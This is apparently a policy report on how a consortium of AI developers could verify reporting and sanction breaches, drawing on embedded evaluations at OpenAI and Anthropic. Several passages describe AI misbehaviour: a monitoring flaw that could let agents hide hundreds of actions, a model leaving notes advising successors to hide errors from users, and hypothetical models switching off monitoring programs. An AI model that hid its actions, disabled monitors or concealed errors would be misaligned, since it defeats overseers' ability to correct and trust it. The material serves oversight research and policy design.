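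Anthropic found no model from either company that was "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly at odds with its developer's intentions, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. The scores depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts. Even if the tests had found no misbehaviour, the rate in such situations could still have been as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three, and that limit would have held only if the prompts had been a random sample.

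The investigators of the Hugging Face attack in the summer of 2026 worked on site at OpenAI, but only briefly. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit at first had two days there, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR published the findings on 26 August.

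METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

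Anthropic pledged in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The most detailed outside work at Anthropic since then is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says the study began well before the pledge and is separate from it (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*, 2026).

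METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). It saw data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. But it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It also had less access than an employee, because staff couldn't discuss model architectures with it.

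METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own safety reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with a later report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A consortium should therefore ask its evaluators separately whether a claim is true, whether the member's evidence supports it and whether the model has crossed a threshold that triggers other duties.

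On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

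Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab can ask for more access during the project and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs.

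| Arrangement | Access | Staff contact | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–OpenAI cross-tests | Public models, with some filters relaxed | The teams exchanged results before release | June to early July 2025 | Each company published its own findings |
| Hugging Face investigation | Some of OpenAI's records of the incident | A technical contact at OpenAI | Six days on site | Public report |
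| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code and documents on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Broad summary; no right to disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data on models, compute and staffing | About 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Conclusions; METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, data, training results and saved versions of agreed models | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Four months | Two reports, subject to redaction requests |
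| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and training and monitoring records from one large run | On agreed terms | First phase covers one run | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models with their raw reasoning; selected tests | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Released models only, subject to redaction requests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Continuing, during training runs | Some findings as the work goes on |

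### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's project is the best worked example because Apollo has set out in advance the claims it will test. A team of six will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the four claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

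The claim that "training did not incentivize subversion" would be false if models earned higher rewards by subverting their controls. Apollo can see the models' attempts at training tasks, the available reasoning, and the rewards. If attempts that disabled a safety check averaged a reward of 0.7, and honest attempts at the same tasks averaged 0.5, training favoured subversion. The evidence would be stronger if versions saved later in training disabled the check more often.

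Apollo could start with an incident reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. The training records might show whether hiding errors earned a higher reward, which the instructions alone don't show.

A single reproducible case would refute the claim that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. A developer could dismiss a damaging test as unrealistic, and therefore not "strong", after seeing the result, so the two sides should agree beforehand on which tests count and how much effort the testers may use. If Apollo finds nothing, that will be only weak evidence of safety, because the models may have recognised the tests.

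A single record could also refute the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", but sampling can't prove it. If OpenAI's staff had used the models in 10 million sessions and Apollo found nothing in a random 30,000, as many as 1,000 sessions could still contain an attempt. Apollo would have to search all the records automatically.

The claim also depends on which models and periods OpenAI agrees to include. An attempt by an excluded model, or one made a week before the period starts, wouldn't count. The choice of period matters because California's lawsuit alleges that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

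To refute the claim that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", Apollo would need a case in which a model subverted its controls and its reasoning gave no sign of it. Apollo could look for one by training copies of a model to misbehave and checking whether OpenAI's monitors catch it. If the monitors caught 60 out of 60 such cases, Apollo could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of similar cases, though real subversion might be harder to spot.

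This last claim affects how much Apollo can learn about internal use. If automatic monitors miss half of all attempts and there was only one, a search of every record has a 50% chance of finding nothing. Apollo should therefore test the monitors before relying on a search that finds nothing.

### How redactions limit the finding

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo's team and keep evidence out of Apollo's reports. It can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

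According to press accounts, OpenAI will be able to limit the evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says OpenAI "may request redactions of confidential information", including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a model switched off its monitoring in March, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers won't learn what happened.

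Apollo might therefore publish a finding that a model had attempted subversion, without the transcript. The public would have to trust Apollo's judgement, but a consortium's panel could hardly impose a $2 billion penalty on that basis. The panel would need to see the transcript in confidence and let the member respond to it, so the consortium agreement should give the panel the unredacted report, as Transluce's terms do for the board committee.

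METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing what is driving the speed-up would have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. A consortium that required members to share training methods would require much of the information that Anthropic removed, so its members couldn't use this reason to withhold it from one another.

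### Scope and independence

Critics argue that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries its staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to report a hidden problem that way, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outsiders.

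Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and sets different terms for each group. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks the programme clearly fails to meet Altman's pledge. To him, Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI.

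OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

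The critics are right about the promise, because Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. But OpenAI is right that its assessors will see much more than Anthropic's testers saw in 2025, including raw reasoning and model versions from the middle of training. OpenAI's point about standards is weaker, since Transluce will report its working conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

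Payment can also affect an evaluator's independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges a market rate, never makes its fee depend on the result, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator still has an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again.

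A consortium could remove that pressure by collecting the fees from all members and assigning the evaluators itself. A member could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose a friendlier one or negotiate its own terms. The evaluators should also be able to speak privately with any employee involved in the claim.

### When the evaluator is a rival

The Straits Times reports that companies already worry that outside evaluators could take their secrets to competitors. A rival therefore can't safely have the access that Apollo or METR needs. The 2025 cross-tests avoided this problem by using public models, so they couldn't examine training records or internal use.

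A rival knows what to look for, since it has probably seen similar problems in its own models. But it knows its own models better than its competitor's, which can distort a comparison. Bowman and colleagues gave this as one reason they didn't make precise comparisons. They also had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro because it didn't work with their testing tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations for both companies' models, usually without being told which model it was judging. It might still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

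Testing by a rival also changes the motives. A company gains customers if its rival's model looks dangerous, so it may exaggerate what it finds. If the rival will test its own model next, both may prefer to criticize each other less harshly. Exchanging results before publication helps correct mistakes, but it also lets the two companies agree on softer wording.

A consortium could use rivals' knowledge without letting them judge the results. Each member would write tests and give them to a neutral evaluator, who would run them on every other member's models and keep the transcripts confidential. With ten members, each model would face nine sets of tests that its own developer hadn't seen. A reported failure would count only if the evaluator could reproduce it.

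## Deciding on a breach and choosing the sanction

When an inspector finds a suspicious file, somebody still has to decide whether it proves a breach, whether the member has an innocent explanation and what penalty fits. American universities already have a procedure for such decisions, because the government requires them to investigate misconduct in the health research it funds. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the current rules in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which covers allegations that institutions have received since 1 January 2026.

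### What the panel must prove

Under these rules, falsification means tampering with research materials, equipment or methods, or altering or leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the work. This would cover a member that runs five safety tests and reports only the four it passed. Honest errors and differences of opinion don't count as misconduct.

A finding of misconduct has three requirements, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A preponderance of the evidence must support the allegation, meaning it is more likely true than not.

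A consortium should drop the first requirement. AI developers have often published the best of many attempts, so a member accused of selective reporting could reply that its rivals do the same. The panel should instead compare the member's conduct with the consortium's own written reporting rules.

Under the HHS rules, people act recklessly if they are indifferent to a known risk of misconduct. A member's research officer would be reckless if she certified that there were no unreported results without asking the research teams, even though a colleague had warned her that one team was hiding something. Without the warning, she might only be careless, which isn't misconduct. A consortium could cover that case by making the failure to ask a breach in itself. A missed deadline should also count as a breach without proof of intent, though intent should affect the penalty.

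The standard of proof may be too low for a penalty of billions of dollars. In the earlier example of warning signs, cases with two independent signs involved withholding 88% of the time. Two signs would therefore satisfy the standard even if nobody had seen the hidden method, and about one in eight penalties based on them would fall on an innocent member. The panel should require direct evidence, such as code or training records, before it finds that a member withheld a result.

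For the heaviest sanctions, the consortium could also require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter American standard of proof. But if this cut the chance of proving a breach from 30% to 20%, the minimum penalty needed to deter a breach would rise from 3.3 to 5 times the gain.

Members may also destroy evidence. The institution normally has to prove its case. But if a researcher knowingly destroys the relevant records after learning of the allegation, or claims to have them and refuses to hand them over, the rules count that as evidence of misconduct. This rule would not cover a member that deleted its logs before anyone accused it. The consortium should set how long members must keep their logs and treat missing ones as a breach.

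The HHS rules generally cover only misconduct from the six years before the allegation, unless the researcher has since reused the false result for their own benefit. A consortium could similarly restart its time limit whenever a member uses a hidden method in a new model.

### From allegation to appeal

An HHS case starts with a quick check that the allegation is credible and specific. The institution then holds an inquiry, which should take no more than 90 days, to decide whether the case deserves an investigation. The investigation must start within 30 days of that decision and normally finish within 180 days. Investigators interview the accused and the relevant witnesses, and the accused has 30 days to comment on the draft report and the evidence. The official who makes the institution's final decision can't be the one who runs its misconduct procedure.

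The Office of Research Integrity, part of HHS, then reviews the case and can make its own finding. The accused has 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, who uses only the existing record to decide whether the finding is reasonable and free of material errors. The judge's ruling is a recommendation to a senior health official.

The institution must secure the research records, if possible before or when it tells the accused about the allegation. A consortium's inspector should likewise copy the logs first, and members would have to agree to this when they join.

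The procedure is too slow for a consortium. The inquiry and investigation can take 300 days, including the gap between them, and a member earning $100 million a month from a hidden method would make almost $1 billion in that time. Limits of 30 days for the inquiry and 60 for the investigation would reduce that gain to about $300 million.

HHS findings and sanctions also have no effect while the accused pursues an appeal within the department. A consortium has good reason to wait for the appeal before sharing a member's method with rivals, who can't forget what they have learned. But the member should have to give a full description of the method to a neutral holder at once and put any fine into escrow, an account that neither side controls. If the member loses, it should also repay what it earned from the method during the appeal.

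### Who can judge a rival

Universities can investigate under the HHS rules because the accused is always an individual. In a consortium the accused is usually a whole company, which can't be its own judge. The other members aren't suitable judges either, because they could obtain a rival's method and perhaps a share of the fine by finding against it, and two members that had secretly traded methods would vote to protect each other.

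FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), lets people from the industry judge other firms. Its enforcement staff bring a case before a panel of three, usually a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The firm can appeal to a council that includes outsiders, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can find panellists who don't compete directly with the accused. A consortium of ten AI developers would struggle to do this, because most people with recent experience of frontier training work for a member or own shares in one.

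FINRA's power also comes from federal law. Brokers generally have to belong to it to do business with the public, so a firm that is expelled generally can't continue that business. The SEC supervises FINRA, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

SAFA's planners have given up on a federal role for now. Graham Steele argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, 2026). Dario Amodei has also called for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral. Without federal backing, a FINRA-style panel would be made up of competitors, and a member could escape its orders by leaving.

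A private consortium would do better with outside arbitrators. Members would agree by contract to accept the arbitrators' decisions, which courts in more than 170 countries enforce under the New York Convention of 1958, usually without reconsidering the merits. In ordinary commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and is tempted to choose someone sympathetic. The consortium could instead keep a list of a dozen retired judges and academic researchers with no financial ties to any member, and draw three names at random for each case.

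These arbitrators would know less about frontier training than industry panellists, so they would need a neutral technical adviser. They also couldn't easily force outsiders, such as a cloud provider, to hand over evidence. If the government later passed a law backing the consortium, a FINRA-style body with independent panellists would be stronger.

### Eight sanctions in order of severity

HHS describes its sanctions as remedial. They range from correcting the research record to supervising a researcher's work or ending a grant. When choosing among them, HHS considers whether the misconduct was deliberate, whether it was part of a pattern, how much harm it did, and whether the researcher admitted it or retaliated against witnesses. A consortium could use the same factors to choose from a longer list of sanctions.

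| Sanction | Cost to the offender | Cost to the other members | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Staff time and embarrassment | Redoing work that relied on the false report | The offender has already profited |
| Closer inspection | Disruption and more exposure of its secrets | Inspectors' pay | The hidden work leaves few records |
| Suspended access | Others' results for a fixed period | Little, if the offender must keep sharing | The offender doesn't need the results, or a partner passes them on |
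| Forfeited deposit | The deposit | Their own money tied up in deposits | The possible gain is too large for the deposit |
| Compulsory sharing | The rest of its lead | Almost nothing | Most of the profit has already been made |
| Fine | Money beyond the deposit | Legal costs and delay | The offender can't pay, or a court won't enforce it |
| Exclusion of named individuals | Experienced staff and their reputations | Those people's help with joint work | The company blames a junior employee |
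| Expulsion | All future shared results | The offender's future results | The offender is far enough ahead to manage alone |

Requiring a member to correct its report fixes the record but doesn't deter breaches, because a member that is caught only has to report what it should have reported anyway. Closer inspection makes the penalty needed to deter a breach much smaller. Raising the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, for example, cuts the minimum penalty by four fifths.

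Suspending access would cost the member in the opening example $300 million a round. A suspended member should still receive safety findings, because withholding them would also punish its users.

A deposit is money that each member hands over when it joins and loses if it breaks the rules. The consortium already holds the money, so it doesn't need to sue a member that refuses to pay. If the consortium has a 30% chance of proving a breach, a $500 million deposit deters breaches that would gain a member up to $150 million. But if a member could earn 10% on that money in its own business and escrow pays 4%, the deposit costs it $30 million a year. A start-up with $1.5 billion in assets would have to tie up a third of them.

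Large members could deposit shares instead. If a company worth $100 billion deposits 1% of its shares, it has $1 billion at stake. If a hidden breakthrough then triples the company's value, the deposit grows to $3 billion, so the penalty rises with the company's lead. A trustee should sell any forfeited shares so that competitors don't own parts of one another.

Compulsory sharing gives the other members what they should have had, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose a member withholds a method that earns it $100 million a month, its lead would last 36 months, and the inspector finds the method after 20. The offender loses the remaining $1.6 billion but keeps the first $2 billion, none of which it would have earned if it had reported on time. It may also leave a crucial detail out of the description it hands over, so the panel should make it lend its engineers until another member's team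 has reproduced the result.

A fine can take away the $2 billion if the offender can pay and a court will enforce it. Its size should follow from the deterrence condition, F ≥ G/p.

The panel could bar the people responsible from signing reports or representing any member in the consortium for, say, three years. A ban on working for any member would hurt them more, but competitors who agree not to hire someone may break antitrust law. The HHS rules require investigators to identify the individuals who committed the misconduct. A consortium's panel should also identify them, including any executive who gave the order. Otherwise a company with a lead worth $2 billion could easily afford to pay an officer $10 million to sign a false certificate and accept the ban.

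### Why expulsion may free the leader

An expelled member loses the others' results, but it also stops sharing its own and no longer has to admit inspectors. For a company far ahead of the rest, this may be a good bargain. In the earlier example, expulsion would cost the leader only $10 million a round. If its results were worth $50 million a round to each of nine other members, they would together lose $450 million a round, and the leader would know that this gave them a strong reason not to expel it.

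Suspension hurts the leader more if it must keep sharing its own results while losing access to the others', which are worth $210 million a round. But the leader may resign instead. If each future round counts for 95% as much as the one before, serving a two-round suspension and then returning to normal membership leaves the leader about $210 million worse off than resigning at once. It will therefore stay only if resigning would forfeit a deposit larger than that.

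The agreement should also let the consortium keep a departing member's deposit for perhaps two years, while inspectors check whether the member has reported everything from before it left. Expulsion works better against members that need the others' results and those that refuse to comply with a milder sanction.

### When courts refuse to enforce a penalty

American courts generally let the parties to a contract agree in advance on the damages for a breach, as long as the amount is reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss. If it is unreasonably large, the courts treat it as a penalty and won't enforce it. This rule conflicts with the deterrence condition, which in the earlier example required a $5 billion fine, almost 17 times the $300 million that the breach cost the other members.

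English law is somewhat more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. It upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator lost nothing directly from the overstay. A consortium could argue that its members' interest in keeping everyone sharing is worth more than the loss from any one breach. It is doubtful that this would justify $5 billion.

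Arbitration lowers the risk because courts seldom overturn an award, but some risk remains. A court might also order the consortium to return an excessive deposit, but the offender would have to sue to get it back.

The consortium could instead reward members that comply. For example, each member might pay a $200 million annual fee and get $190 million back after a clean inspection. The rule against penalties concerns payments triggered by a breach, so a court should be more willing to accept a refund for good conduct, unless it sees the refund as a disguised penalty. The refund is still far too small to deter anyone from hiding a major breakthrough.

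The safest claim is for the loss the other members can prove. The rest of the penalty would have to come from sanctions the consortium can apply without a court's help, such as suspending access.

### An industry code without sanctions

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

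King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme worked. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sectors were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies on companies that joined or left, and few did. Members may also have appeared to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The evidence that the programme slowed improvement is therefore weak, but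 there is no evidence in the data that it helped.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total might have wrongly credited Responsible Care. A consortium could likewise mistake rapid progress in AI for a sign that its members were sharing their results.

The chief executives' signatures, which resemble the quarterly certificate in the sample disclosure clause, seem to have achieved little when nobody outside the company checked the report. The membership pattern is also a warning for an AI consortium. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection, where the worst performers have most to gain from joining. Weak AI developers could join to receive better methods and look responsible while contributing little.

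King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful, but it had fewer members than the programme, and they competed less.

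By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its rules, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since written that effective schemes rely on pressure from outside the industry, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*).

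### A daily fine that nobody imposed

Clinical trials show that sponsors may fail to report results when a large penalty is not enforced. A US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine offenders $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a year's delay, but by 2016 it had never done so, according to *The TrialsTracker*. Regulations in force since January 2017 set out which trials the duty covers (*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*), so vague wording can't explain much of the non-compliance since then.

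DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked sponsors' compliance by downloading the registry's data every month from March 2018 to September 2019 (HealthExec). Only 41% of the trials due to report had done so on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail to*, 2020). Late reports brought the total to 64% (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*). Compliance wasn't improving, and DeVito and colleagues thought the lack of enforcement was the likely reason. Even with a 1% chance of a fine, a year's delay would have cost a sponsor only $36,500 on average.

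Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule far more often than companies did. This may be because companies have staff who handle regulation and need the FDA's approval to sell their products, so they care about their standing with the agency even if they don't expect a fine. A consortium may have similar influence over members who need something from it every month.

The legal duty may also have had some effect without fines. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials, almost none of which were thought to fall under the US law. In October 2020, about 90% of the trials due to report had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in the American study. The two groups differ in many other ways, and some of the British results may have appeared in journals, so the law probably explains only part of the gap.

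Enforcement has been slow since then. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the duty also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. The FDA issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. More recently, *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* still described under-reporting as a problem.

Both the chemical association and the FDA had discretion to impose a severe sanction, and neither did. A consortium could avoid this by making small penalties automatic. The registrar might deduct $100,000 from a member's deposit for each day a report was late, without waiting for a panel, and refund the money if the member later showed that the report wasn't due. DeVito and colleagues also recommend publishing each sponsor's compliance record, which a consortium could do from the registrar's dated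 receipts.

### When the members are states

No court can reliably collect a fine from a powerful state. The draft superintelligence treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 relies instead on economic sanctions, visa bans and control of the AI chip supply. If these fail, the coalition would disrupt projects aimed at superintelligence. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

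Nuclear safeguards separate fact-finding from the choice of sanction more clearly. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report suspected breaches to its director general, who passes them to a board of 35 states. The board can find a state in non-compliance, call on it to remedy the breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto such an order.

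Deciding on a breach and imposing a sanction can take years. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed that December. In 2011 the board referred Syria over a suspected secret reactor, and the Security Council took no action. A consortium member with a lead in AI could develop several generations of models in the four years the Iranian case took.

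The proposed Executive Council could act faster against a small state, because at first only two governments would need to agree. It would be much weaker against its own members, because neither could outvote the other. If the United States accused China of a hidden project, or the reverse, the accuser's main remedy would be to act alone or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify the other's compliance.

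States sharing research could adopt the IAEA's separation of roles but add deadlines. A technical body might have 60 days to report its findings to all members, even if governments had not agreed on a response. Each state could then suspend its own sharing or chip exports without waiting for a vote.

### Three cases

Suppose a reportable training method first appears in a member's records on 1 March. The sample clause requires notice by 15 March, but the notice arrives on 24 April, 40 days late. No inquiry has begun, and the member hasn't used the method in a product. The registrar deducts $4 million in daily charges. If the head start was worth $6 million, the panel takes the remaining $2 million so that the member gains nothing from the delay.

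The case is more serious if the member's research officer certified on 31 March that there was nothing to report. If she asked every team and one team leader hid the method from her, the panel should bar that leader. If she never asked, she should lose the right to sign certificates, and the member should face closer inspection for a year.

In the second case, a member runs five safety tests and reports four. In the missing test, its model switched off a monitoring program in 3 of 200 attempts. The member says it omitted the test because it was faulty. The panel should ask for evidence that the fault was real and that the engineers applied the same standard to the tests the model passed. If they looked for faults only after seeing the bad result, and did not disclose the test, the omission was probably deliberate.

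The member should then correct its report within 14 days and pay a neutral evaluator to repeat all five tests. For the next year, it should register every safety test before running it. The profit from hiding one test is hard to calculate, so the agreement could set a fixed forfeit, such as $50 million of the deposit. If the model is already in use, the panel should immediately warn the other members and affected customers.

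In the third case, a member has hidden a method that halves the compute needed for training. The member has earned $100 million a month for 20 months, and its officer has signed six false certificates. An inspector finds the method in the code of a declared run, along with messages in which the chief scientist tells the team to leave the method off the list. The panel orders the member to hand over the method and bars both the officer and the chief scientist for three years.

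With a 5% monthly chance of discovery, the member must also lose at least $2 billion. Compulsory sharing doesn't count towards this, because the calculation already assumes that the profits stop when the inspector finds the method. Suppose the other members can prove losses of $1.3 billion, the deposit is $500 million, and one round without access to others' results costs the member $300 million. The total is $2.1 billion. If a court ruled that the deposit counted towards the damages, the total would fall to $1.6 billion, and the panel would need to add two rounds of suspension.

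A typical member would probably serve the suspension, because the later rounds are worth more to it than the ones it loses. A leader that gained only $10 million a round from membership would probably resign. The other members would still have its method and a claim for damages, but they would have no right to its next breakthrough.

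## Penalties in law, and the limits antitrust law sets

A leader that resigns from a consortium escapes most of its sanctions but is still subject to the law. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that let governments fine AI developers for false or missing safety information, whereas the White House Accord carries no penalties. The American fines are tiny compared with what a lead in AI may be worth, and none of the four laws requires a company to share a breakthrough with its rivals.

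### Fines for false or missing safety information

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, apply to large developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With every new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

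*California § 22757.15* (2025) allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties as California's law. An amendment cut its maximum fines by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same maximums as the amended New York law (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

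The EU's fines are much larger. *Article 101* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum | Use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and serious incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
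| RAISE Act (New York) | Nearly the same, plus a disclosure statement about the company's ownership and contacts | Attorney general; a state office for the disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement | None: in force from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None: in force from 1 January 2027 |
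| Article 101 (EU AI Act) | Follow the rules for general-purpose models; answer requests accurately; give access for evaluations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine; the power began on 2 August 2026 |

Article 101 of the EU AI Act applies to negligent breaches as well as intentional ones. It lets the Commission fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, without proving what an evaluation would have found. A consortium should adopt the same rule, because otherwise a member with something to hide could fare better by refusing an inspection than by allowing it.

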